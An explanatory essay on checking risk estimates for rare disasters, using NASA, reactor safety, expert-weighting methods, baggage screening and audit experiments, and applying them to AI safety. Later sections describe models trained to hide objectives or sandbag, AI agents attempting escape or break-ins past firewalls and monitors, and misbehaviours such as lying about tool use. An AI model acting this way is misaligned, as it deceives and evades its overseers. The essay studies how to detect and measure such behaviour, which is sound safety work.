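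NASA flew the Shuttles 135 times and lost two of them, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. The chance of losing at least two would be about 39% if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, and about one in a million if it was 1 in 100,000.

The managers were clearly wrong, but Feynman collected the engineers' estimate after the accident, when everyone knew that NASA had lost one Shuttle in 25 flights, so hindsight may have influenced it. A review for the US Air Force is a better test, because Weatherwax and Colglazier completed it in 1983, before the accident. They estimated that the Shuttle's solid-fuel boosters would fail in about 1 in 35 launches, based partly on the record of earlier rockets. Feynman noted that 121 of almost 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed, or about 4%, though he expected a mature design to do better. NASA's management preferred its own judgement to the reviewers'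 figure.

NASA's later analysis suggests that the engineers were also too optimistic. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin et al., 2011) recalculated the risk of past flights using what NASA had since learned about the Shuttle's faults. It put the risk at about 1 in 10 for the early flights and about 1 in 90 by the end of the programme.

The early flights can't show whether the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 or the recalculated 1 in 10 was nearer the truth. NASA had about a 22% chance of losing at least one Shuttle in the first 25 flights if the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, and about a 27% chance of losing no more than one if it was 1 in 10. The recalculation is also a model's estimate and could be wrong. But if it is roughly right, the engineers underestimated the risk about tenfold, even though they were far more realistic than their managers.

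Before Challenger, the managers could point to 24 flights without a loss. This was very little evidence for their estimate, because NASA would have had a 79% chance of the same record even if the risk of a loss had been 1 in 100 per flight. The failure rate of earlier rockets was much more informative, even though they were not Shuttles.

### Reactor meltdowns

The Reactor Safety Study, also called WASH-1400, was the first major attempt to calculate the risk of nuclear power from fault trees and the failure rates of parts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published it in 1975. It estimated that a reactor had about a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts.

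In 1978, a committee led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study for the Commission. The committee praised its methods but was "certain that the error bands are understated", though it couldn't say by how much. Its reasons included poor data and poor statistics. Slovic and colleagues add that the study set its error bands using a procedure that experiments had linked to overconfidence. When people in experiments gave ranges that should have missed the true value 2% of the time, the ranges missed it 20 to 50% of the time.

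Six months after the Lewis review, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The Chernobyl accident followed in 1986, and three reactors melted down at Fukushima in 2011. The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, about 5,000 of them in the United States. How far off the 1975 estimate was depends on which accidents are counted.

| What to count | Number | Observed rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least this many if the estimate was right |
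|---|---|---|---|
| US water-cooled reactors that melted | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 22% |
| Major accidents worldwide | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 8% |
| Reactors in those accidents | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.4% |
| The same five, plus three earlier or smaller melts | 8 | 1 in 2,500 | 0.001% |

The three additional cases are the partial melts at the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980.

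Defenders of the study can reasonably object to most of these comparisons. It analysed two American water-cooled reactors and applied the results to about a hundred similar ones. Chernobyl, Fermi 1 and the Saint-Laurent reactors had very different designs from these. The three Fukushima reactors failed because of the same tsunami, so counting them as independent failures exaggerates the evidence against the estimate. But an analysis that treats reactors separately will miss such shared failures, which are part of the real risk.

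People also disagree about what counts as a melt. About half the core melted at Three Mile Island, which makes the accident a core melt by the study's definition. But the containment building kept in most of the radioactive material, so the accident wasn't a public health disaster, which the study had considered much less likely than a core melt. Three Mile Island therefore isn't evidence that the study underestimated deaths, though critics may cite it that way.

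Later safety improvements make the record harder to interpret. After 1979, American operators trained their staff better, changed their control rooms and shared reports of faults. If these measures reduced the risk, the many years without a serious accident that followed are weak evidence of how safe reactors were in 1975. The study's estimate could have been too low for the old reactors and about right for the improved ones.

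The American record alone is compatible with both the estimate and a risk several times higher, roughly as one would expect from the Lewis committee's criticism of the error bands. The study did better at identifying dangerous sequences of events. It had identified small leaks and operator mistakes as important sources of the total risk, and both contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island.

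INRAG's *Empires built on sand* summarises a paper by Downer and Ramana, who consider reactor safety assessments fundamentally implausible. Their doubts are most convincing for accidents without a long record of similar cases. For core melts in general, the record is now long enough to rule out some very wrong estimates, such as one in a million per reactor-year.

### Understanding a cause

In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, Rae and Alexander ask whether experts' estimates of the risk of a major accident deserve extra weight. They consider whether experts might have data that others lack, understand the causes better, or be unusually good at forecasting in general.

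Some researchers doubt that data helps much with major accidents, since there are few past cases. Even under favourable conditions, experts' advantage over lay people can be small. Insurance underwriters estimated death rates only slightly better than lay people did, even though they dealt with the subject at work. Wright and colleagues reviewed nine studies comparing experts' and lay people's judgements of risk and found little evidence that the experts were more accurate. But many of those studies had no correct answers to check the judgements against, so they don't show that the experts were no better.

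Rae and Alexander find it plausible that experts have an advantage when they understand a local causal mechanism, a limited process whose workings are well known. An engineer can calculate whether a beam will hold a load because a few physical laws determine the result. The advantage shrinks when it is unclear which causes matter. Scientists can predict how a given amount of carbon dioxide will affect the global temperature much better than they can predict how governments will respond.

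The embankment study shows the limits of this claim. The failure of a clay foundation under a weight is a local mechanism, and the engineers were leading specialists, yet none of their ranges contained the actual result. They presumably still knew more than lay people. Understanding a mechanism can justify more trust in an expert's estimate without making the expert's stated confidence correct.

In the other lecture in Baecher and Bonaparte, Rudolph Bonaparte describes a landfill in Maine that collapsed in 1989. A few months earlier, engineers had calculated a safety factor of about 1.0, meaning the ground was barely strong enough to hold the waste. They considered the ground's movement high but acceptable, and work continued. Then someone dug a trench about six feet deep along the foot of the landfill, and 650,000 cubic yards of waste slid away within about a minute.

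The engineers had underestimated both the strength of the soil and the weight of the waste by 25 to 30%, and these errors had opposite effects on the calculated safety margin. The margin they calculated was still small enough to be a clear warning sign. The mistake was to accept it and then allow a change on site that used it up. Bonaparte lists lessons that engineers had learned from such failures by the mid-1990s, but he counts more than one American landfill failure a year since 2010. Confidential reports may be part of the reason failures have continued, since several of the recent cases on his list are not publicly named.

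An AI developer's claim that one filter blocks one known type of attack comes closest to a claim about a local mechanism. Whether a model will contribute to a disaster also depends on its users, other companies' products and the model's behaviour in situations that nobody has tested. The developer's skill with the filter is therefore a much weaker reason to trust her about the disaster than about the filter.

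Rae and Alexander go further when the claimed risk is too low for anyone ever to check. They think an expert's number then really expresses approval of the design and of how people built it. On this reading, a developer who says the risk is one in a million mostly means that the team followed a process she trusts. They would rather have experts describe dangers and the evidence about them than produce a number that looks like a measurement.

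Baecher disagrees about avoiding numbers. Like Hickman, he thinks words such as "likely" are too vague, and he considers it poor practice not to quantify engineering judgement. But he also thinks one should never ask experts directly for the probability of a rare event. Both positions allow engineers to give a number for a soil's strength. The dispute is mainly about whether to put a number on the final risk, which Baecher would do only through a model.

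### Averaging the experts

A company can also ask several experts and average their answers. Suppose two experts put a risk at 2% and 10%, and the true figure is 5%. Their errors are 3 and 5 percentage points, or 4 on average, but the average of their estimates is 6%, which is only 1 point off. Averaging helps here because the true value lies between the two estimates. If the true figure were 15%, both estimates would be too low, and their average would be 9 points off, the same as the experts' average error.

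Averaging is therefore at least as accurate, in this sense, as picking one of the experts at random. Rae and Alexander report that in the experiments Robert Clemen reviewed in 1989, combining forecasts always improved them, and a simple average was often the best method. Many papers have been written on more elaborate methods, but there is little evidence that these are more accurate. For accidents at sea alone, one review found over 30 papers on combining expert opinions using Bayesian networks, which model how causes depend on each other. Most claimed that the method was more objective and less biased, but none showed that it was more accurate.

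Averaging experts' estimates doesn't help when they all err in the same direction. If an AI company asks ten of its own employees, who all share its optimism, the average estimate will be too optimistic as well.

For very small risks, people also have to choose which kind of average to use. The simple average of NASA's two Shuttle estimates, 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000, is about 1 in 200. Averaging them on a logarithmic scale gives about 1 in 3,200. The actual rate of loss was about 1 in 68, so the simple average came closer here, because it gives the most weight to the highest estimate. It would do worse if the highest estimate were far too high. The advice to use a simple average was tested mostly on ordinary quantities, where this choice matters much less.

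### Weighting experts by their answers

The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a different approach, the Classical Method, which gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The organisers know the answers to these "seed" questions, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, chosen so that the expert thinks the true answer has a 5% chance of being below the low value, 50% below the middle and 95% below the high.

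The answers to a perfectly calibrated expert's questions will, over many questions, fall into the four resulting intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these expected shares p, and the shares that the expert actually gets s. With N questions, the method calculates:

D = 2N × Σ s × ln(s/p)

A larger D means a worse match. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance. A chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom gives its approximate value. Suppose two experts each answer ten questions.

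| Expert | Answers in each of the four intervals | D | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| B | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

The method multiplies this score by another that is higher for narrower ranges, and it can exclude experts whose calibration is too poor. If A and B gave equally narrow ranges, A would get more than 400 times as much weight as B.

That is a large difference to base on ten questions. An overconfident expert whose 90% ranges contain the answer only 70% of the time still has about a 15% chance of capturing at least nine of the ten answers. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) list studies that used similar numbers of questions. One on Icelandic eruptions had 14 experts and eight questions, and one on Asian carp in Lake Erie had ten experts and 15 questions.

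Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe doubt that the test measures the right skill. As Rae and Alexander summarise their argument, someone who knows little about the subject but expresses uncertainty well can outscore an overconfident specialist who knows much more. Doing well on questions with known answers also doesn't necessarily mean doing well on the question being studied. Cooke replies that the weights are supposed to reward calibration, not knowledge, and that there is no reason to think calibration won't carry over to that question.

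Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, partly tested this. They used some of the seed questions in each study to set the weights, then scored the combined forecasts on the rest. On a measure that multiplies calibration by narrowness, the weighted forecasts beat a simple average in 26 of 33 studies. But they were less well calibrated than the simple average, and scored higher because their ranges were much narrower. For a safety judgement, a narrower range may not be an improvement if it misses the true value more often.

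Their test also compared seed questions with other seed questions. Whether skill on the seeds carries over to the real question depends on how similar that question is to them, which the people choosing the seeds have to judge. An expert on gas pipes can answer seed questions about past leaks and then estimate future leaks in the same network. Seeds are much harder to find for something that has never happened.

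The method can leave this problem unsolved even in a mature field. Rongen, Morales-Nápoles and Kok, in *Expert judgment-based reliability analysis of the Dutch flood defense system*, applied it to dikes along the Dutch Rhine because engineers often felt that the official calculations overestimated some failure probabilities. The engineers know the dikes well and may have been right. Seed questions could test their calibration on other matters, but dikes fail so rarely that checking their estimates for the dikes themselves would take much longer.

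### From even odds to a million to one

An experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe suggests that people who are well calibrated at ordinary probabilities may not be at extreme ones, even on the same kind of question. Participants chose the more common of two causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. They were reasonably well calibrated at odds of up to 3 to 1. At higher odds, they were wrong far more often than the odds they gave implied.

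| Stated odds of being right | Errors if calibrated | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | about 1% | 27% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 0.1% | 19% |
| 10,000 to 1 | 0.01% | 13% |
| 1,000,000 to 1 or more | 0.0001% or less | 10% |

These people would have seemed well calibrated if tested only on the questions they felt unsure about. Instruction helped a little, but after a 20-minute lecture on probability and calibration, people in another experiment were still wrong 17% of the time when they gave odds of 50 to 1 or more. Well-calibrated people would have been wrong at most 2% of the time. The participants weren't experts, and many people aren't used to expressing beliefs as odds, so professionals might do better, but not necessarily.

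If the risks a team puts at 1% turn out to happen 5% of the time, a reader could multiply its 1% estimates by five, but the same correction may be quite wrong for its estimates of one in a million. Jon Baron, a psychologist quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), expects no mathematical fix for overconfident ranges to work consistently, though changing how people think about the question might help a lot.

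Baecher instead proposes asking experts about the parts of a problem, where their experience is relevant, and using a model to calculate the probability of the rare event. An AI developer could estimate how often an AI model refuses a certain kind of request and how often a monitor catches the requests it doesn't refuse, then test both estimates. In earlier work, Wright and colleagues found that probabilities calculated from people's answers about the parts were no better calibrated than direct answers about the whole. That work was about ordinary events, so breaking up the problem may help more with rare ones. But the developer would still have to judge whether the two safeguards fail independently.

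## Ways to create safety feedback artificially

Dikes rarely fail, and no AI model has caused a catastrophe, so experts on either can't check their estimates by waiting for disasters. An organisation can score them on other outcomes instead. It can plant faults and see whether the experts find them, work out how close past incidents came to an accident, or ask for predictions that it can check within months.

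### Planting faults in software

Suppose a manager secretly puts 20 faults into a program and then asks inspectors to examine it. They find 15 of the planted faults and 30 real ones. If both kinds are equally hard to find, the inspectors also found about three-quarters of the real faults. That means the program had about 40 real faults (30/0.75), and about ten have not been found.

With only 20 planted faults, this estimate is rough. Finding 15 of 20 is compatible with a detection rate from about 51% to 91%, so the program could have had between 33 and 59 real faults.

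Assuming that planted and real faults are equally easy to find can cause a larger error. A manager is likely to plant simple mistakes, such as a wrong sign in a formula, while the real faults may come from two teams misunderstanding each other. If real faults are half as easy to find as planted ones, the inspectors found only 37.5% of them, and 50 remain instead of 10. The inspection results would be the same in both cases.

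The manager can also use planted faults to check the inspectors' calibration. Before revealing the answers, he asks each inspector how likely each file she passed is to still contain a planted fault. If she says 5% for each of 100 files and 20 of them still contain one, she learns that day that she was overconfident.

### Rare targets in baggage scans

Airports use a system called Threat Image Projection to add pictures of guns or explosives to X-ray images of real bags during everyday screening. When a screener spots one, the system immediately tells her it was fake. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

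Real weapons are rare in baggage, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) calls the resulting performance "disturbingly inaccurate". In one artificial baggage task, reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate (*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*). Professional screeners and radiologists show the effect too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

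Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 results from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer that no target was there, but they weren't reliably worse at telling targets from other items. The shift was larger in studies where people learned after every trial whether they were right. The largest shifts tended to come from small studies, so publication bias may have exaggerated the average shift.

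This complicates the idea that more feedback makes people better judges of safety. If one bag in a hundred contains a weapon, a screener who always answers "no weapon" will hear that she was right 99% of the time. Her readiness to say no would be sensible if all mistakes were equally bad, but missing a weapon is far worse than searching a harmless bag. Someone who reviews AI conversations for rare signs of serious misbehaviour could also become too ready to conclude that nothing is wrong, although these experiments tested visual search, not reading.

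Planted targets can partly correct the drift. An earlier study by Wolfe and others tried seven remedies, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The bursts also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues instead scattered planted targets through a task in which students looked for a letter among similar shapes. This increased hits without increasing false alarms. In one experiment, the share of real targets found rose from 68% to 76%.

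The benefit didn't extend to targets that nobody planted. In another of their experiments, people looked for both T and O. When all the planted targets were the same letter, people found that letter more often but did no better with the other one. Eye tracking suggested that this was because people looked first at shapes resembling the letter that the researchers had planted most. The researchers also concluded that planting worked mainly by making targets seem more common, and less through the feedback.

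If planting faults makes people search better, an exercise full of planted faults will overstate how well they do in ordinary work, where they expect to find nothing. Airport screening avoids this by planting threats during ordinary work, but someone still has to collect the results. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) wasn't yet using the system when *Airport Passenger Screening* described its plans in 2003. GAO, the US government's audit office, later found that airports hadn't sent complete results to the TSA's national database, which made the results less useful for training. The TSA issued new procedures in October 2016. GAO withheld the screeners' scores from its published report because the data were sensitive, classified or unreliable, so the public can't tell how good the screeners are.

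### Models with hidden objectives

AI researchers can plant a fault in a model by training it to behave badly and then training it not to admit this. Marks and colleagues did so in 2025 for an "auditing game". They gave their model a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its answers were scored, and four teams tried to discover the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. Those three had the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data, while the fourth could only send it messages.

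Four teams are too few to show how much of the difference came from access and how much from skill. But in Taylor and colleagues' 2025 game, auditors who could only send messages also failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

A game with people is hard to repeat, because the players know the answer afterwards. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI system as the auditor and built 56 faulty models for it to examine. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The auditor examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each time, it then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right.

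The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of attempts when it used only ordinary conversation. The best tool raised this to 58% by using another AI model to write many varied text openings for the faulty model to continue. Some tools lowered the success rate. It fell to 22.3% with one that altered the model's internal activity to make its answers more honest, partly because the answers described faults the models didn't have and the auditor followed these false leads.

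The way the researchers planted the fault mattered about as much as the choice of tool. They taught some models the faulty behaviour with documents describing it and others with example conversations, and they used two methods to train the models not to confess. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% with the hardest.

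This shows how fragile the fault-seeding estimate would be for AI. An auditor that finds three real faults in a new model would estimate a total of about six if it assumed a 51.3% detection rate, but about 14 if it assumed 22.2%. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which kind of planted fault best resembles those in future models, and warn that testing on one kind could create false confidence. They also note that narrow training of this sort leaves traces inside a model, which may make a planted fault easier to find than one that emerged gradually.

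All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often the auditor would wrongly flag a model without one. An auditor who always expects a fault may also search harder than one who expects a new product to be fine. A developer could deal with both problems by mixing a few faulty models with many sound ones and asking its safety staff for the probability that each model is faulty. Comparing those probabilities with which models were actually faulty would measure the staff's calibration, which the auditing games didn't measure.

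### From a broken generator to the chance of a meltdown

Using real incidents removes the doubt about whether planted faults are realistic, but somebody has to work out how close each incident came to an accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has done this since 1979 in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. The Lewis committee, which had criticised the error bands in the 1975 reactor study, recommended this work.

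The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* explains that analysts rank events at American nuclear plants by one of two probabilities. If something happened that could start an accident, such as a loss of outside electricity, they calculate the chance that it would have led to core damage. If equipment was merely out of order, they calculate how much this raised the chance of core damage. A rise of at least one in a million makes the fault a precursor.

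For example, the NRC lists an April 2024 fault at the FitzPatrick plant in New York State, where a failed gasket caused an oil leak in an emergency diesel generator. These generators power a plant's safety systems if outside electricity fails. The NRC rated the fault "white", the second lowest of four levels of seriousness.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how such a calculation works for a plant with two generators. In one case, a generator is broken for four months, with a 1% chance of losing outside power in that time. In the other, the plant loses outside power, but neither generator is known to be faulty.

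| Step towards core damage | Generator broken for four months | Outside power lost |
|---|---|---|
| Plant loses outside power | 1% | 100% |
| First generator fails | 100% | 2% |
| Second generator fails | 2% | 2% |
| Crew doesn't restore power in time | 3% | 3% |
| Chance of core damage | 6 in a million | 12 in a million |

The analysts set the probability of whatever actually went wrong to 100% and keep the usual probabilities for everything else. In the first case, they also subtract the risk the plant would have run with a working generator, about 0.1 in a million. Both events count as precursors if a threshold of one in a million applies to both.

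The six-in-a-million figure is calculated, so nobody can check it against an outcome. But plants test their generators often enough to count the failures. If generators fail 6% of the time instead of the estimated 2%, the analysts learn that they underestimated the probability of this step by a factor of three.

Adding up the chance of core damage from each precursor also gives a rough estimate of the overall risk. If 1,000 reactor-years produced 20 events that each had a one in 1,000 chance of core damage, the expected rate would be one core damage event per 50,000 reactor-years. But the estimate is only as accurate as the list of steps. If a flood could disable both generators at once and the analysts left it out, every figure in the table would be too low.

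### What a scale for AI incidents would need

Suppose an AI agent uses a stolen password to try to reach another company's server, and only a firewall stops it. To rate this incident as the NRC would, analysts would need an end state as specific as core damage. "Serious harm" is too vague, but "the developer can no longer shut the system down" might be specific enough. The analysts would also have to list the safeguards between the incident and that end state, and estimate how often each fails when the earlier ones have already failed.

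Those failure rates would be hard to get. An agent that is trying to escape may wait until the firewall is down, whereas a generator's breakdown isn't timed to coincide with a storm. Multiplying the average failure rates would then make the incident seem less dangerous than it was. Developers could measure some of the rates by planting escape attempts and counting how many the monitor catches. But they replace their models far more often than nuclear plants replace their generators, so the measurements would soon be out of date.

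Analysts would also need reports of incidents that harmed nobody. American nuclear plants have to report certain events, and the NRC analyses them itself. AI companies disclosed several break-ins by their own agents in 2026, so such a programme would have material to analyse, but voluntary disclosures may leave out the most embarrassing incidents. Companies would also have to report how much they used their models, because ten escape attempts in a thousand hours of work are much more worrying than ten in a million.

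Until the failure rates are known, analysts could rank incidents by how many working safeguards remained. An attempt that only the firewall stood ready to stop would rank as more serious than one that also faced a monitor and a human check. This ranking wouldn't produce a probability of disaster, but a company could predict how many incidents of each rank it would have in the next three months, and then count them.

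### Predicting how the next model will behave

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published by OpenAI, tests such short-term predictions. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT. They took real conversations with earlier models, removed the last reply and had GPT-5.4 write a new one. Another OpenAI model checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers used the rates it found as their forecasts. After the release, they measured the rates in real GPT-5.4 conversations in the same way.

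They registered the prediction that these forecasts would beat a very simple one, which assumed each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as with the previous model, GPT-5.2. The results didn't support this. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds, but its average score was no better. The table shows six of the 20 kinds, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Simulation's forecast | GPT-5.2's rate | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
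|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Evaluation awareness | 2.7 | 10.3 | 2.2 |

Calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something, was 21 times more common than forecast. Four other forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, so the errors don't show that OpenAI's staff were optimistic. Still, anyone who relied on these five forecasts would have underestimated how often the behaviours occurred.

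The simulation did better when behaviour changed a lot, beating the simple forecast for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. This is useful because unchanged rates are easy to predict. However, a developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change.

Williams and colleagues also report that the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes, while a test made of difficult prompts got only seven right. These figures combine three releases, and the researchers made the predictions for two of them after the fact. For GPT-5.4 alone, both methods got seven of nine directions right, but the simulation was right about all four large changes and the difficult prompts about only two.

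Even the GPT-5.4 forecasts weren't all made before the model's release. The researchers registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release, and a revised set on 20 April, a day before any of them looked at the results. They later corrected two errors that had both favoured their own method. None of the three versions showed a statistically significant advantage over the simple forecast. The researchers published all three, which makes the exercise more trustworthy than if they had published only the best one.

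One strength of the method is that its simulated conversations are hard for the model to distinguish from real use. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use, it labelled 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of conventional tests.

Using the same checking model to measure both the forecasts and the results is a weakness. If the model can't detect some kind of deception, that deception will be missing from both, and the forecast will look accurate. The researchers also left out business customers, OpenAI's coding product and conversations with attached files, where misbehaviour may differ.

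Outsiders can't easily repeat the test with recent conversations because these are private, as OpenAI acknowledges. When Williams and colleagues used a public collection from 2023 and 2024 instead, the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own data.

OpenAI reports that the method has influenced some of its release decisions. But the study scored a simulation, not the people who make those decisions. There seem to be no published cases of a developer's staff being scored on their predictions of what an outside audit would find.

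Such a test would take little effort. Before each audit, everyone with a say in the release could answer ten questions, such as how likely it is that the auditors will get the model to help with a cyberattack within 40 hours of trying. After five releases, each person would have made 50 forecasts, which is enough to reveal severe overconfidence, for example if someone gave each event a 10% chance and 20 of the 50 happened. The forecasts would reveal much less about the accuracy of one-in-a-million estimates, since people who are well calibrated at ordinary odds can still be badly wrong at extreme ones.

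### Faults nobody thought of

All these methods score people only on the faults that somebody thought to plant, count or ask about. Looking for expected faults can also distract from others. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their auditor summaries from Petri, an automated testing tool whose standard scenarios mostly involve opportunities for serious sabotage. With the summaries, the auditor got better at noticing models that defer to users who are wrong, but it recognised models that withhold information to protect animals in only 37 of 64 attempts, compared with 60 without the summaries.

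OpenAI's method partly avoids this limit because it includes an automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues report that the search would have discovered calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it. But they tested this only in hindsight and on one fairly common behaviour.

For GPT-5.4, researchers predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about three of every 100,000 replies, and their search of real conversations found none. This conclusion assumes that the search detects anything that appears at least ten times in a sample of about 700,000. A separate team could test this assumption by planting unfamiliar behaviours in the sample, though it could plant only behaviours it was able to imagine.

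Very rare failures may not appear in the sample. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

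## Trials and comparisons of independent review

Outside reviewers may notice faults that a company's own tests miss, but a company that chooses and pays its reviewers may get the answer it wants. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the strongest experiment on this problem, which changed who chose, paid and rechecked the auditors who measured factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat.

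### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their pollution to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for an inaccurate report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

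The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a new system for two years, while the other 240 kept the usual one.

| Part of the audit | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid a price it had negotiated | A central fund paid a fixed 45,000 rupees |
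| Rechecking | Very little | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on how well readings matched the rechecks |

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked plants under the usual system, whose auditors didn't know this would happen. These auditors had reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limit, but the share was 56% in the rechecks. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. For particles in smoke, 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the recheck readings.

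The new system reduced the gap between reports and rechecks from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants in the new one, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the smaller gap.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower. A fall of that size in biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, would be about 60 milligrams per litre, twice the legal limit of 30.

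Despite this, the share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties if their pollution was reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also contributed to the average difference. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the difference fell to 0.11 standard deviations, at the edge of statistical significance. They think the extreme readings were real, because the same plants had long records of violations.

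### Four changes in one package

The experiment doesn't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, and they expected the effect of each change to depend on the others. For example, an auditor who gets a higher fee but no rechecks can still invent the readings. Rechecks are also a weak incentive to report accurately if auditors win more business by being lenient.

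Auditors in the new system reported more pollution than auditors in the usual system from the first season, before anyone offered a reward for accuracy, so the other changes probably had some effect. When the reward began in the second year, the pollution they reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations. The reward probably helped too, but every auditor in the new system became eligible for it at the same time, so something else that changed then could have caused the rise. Auditors in the usual system became more accurate after a recheck at one of their plants, which is tentative evidence that rechecking also helps.

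Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They warn that the results might fade over a longer period, for example if the people doing the rechecks began to collude with the auditors.

The experiment is mainly about honesty. An auditor who measures the smoke and writes down a lower number is dishonest rather than miscalibrated, and if he is paid to tell the truth, he can do so without improving his judgement. AI safety reviewers also report measurements, but they often have to judge what those measurements imply about harms that haven't happened.

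### Random inspections in California

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared inspection with no inspection in California workplaces, whereas the Gujarat study compared two kinds of audit. Because the state's safety agency had chosen some workplaces for inspection at random, the researchers could match 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen, and compare how the two groups changed over time.

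Levine (2012) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment, wages, sales or company survival. According to Scientific American's *Job Killer?*, they estimated that extending the inspections nationwide would save about $6 billion.

The injury data came from compensation claims, so employers could have lowered the count by discouraging workers from claiming. But workers would probably give up small claims first, which would raise the average cost of the remaining ones. Instead, total costs fell by a larger percentage than the number of injuries, which suggests a real improvement, although a few very expensive claims can change the total a lot.

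The study is good evidence that outside inspection can reduce harm as well as improve paperwork. It doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the inspectors' independence, because no employer chose its own inspector. Government inspectors can also order changes, which a reviewer who only writes a report cannot do.

### Trials that the manufacturer pays for

Medicine has far more data on how study results differ by funder, but the data are observational. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane systematic review of 75 papers, compared drug and medical device studies sponsored by the manufacturer with studies that had other sponsors. Manufacturer-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if half of the other studies had favourable results, about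 64% of the manufacturer-sponsored ones would.

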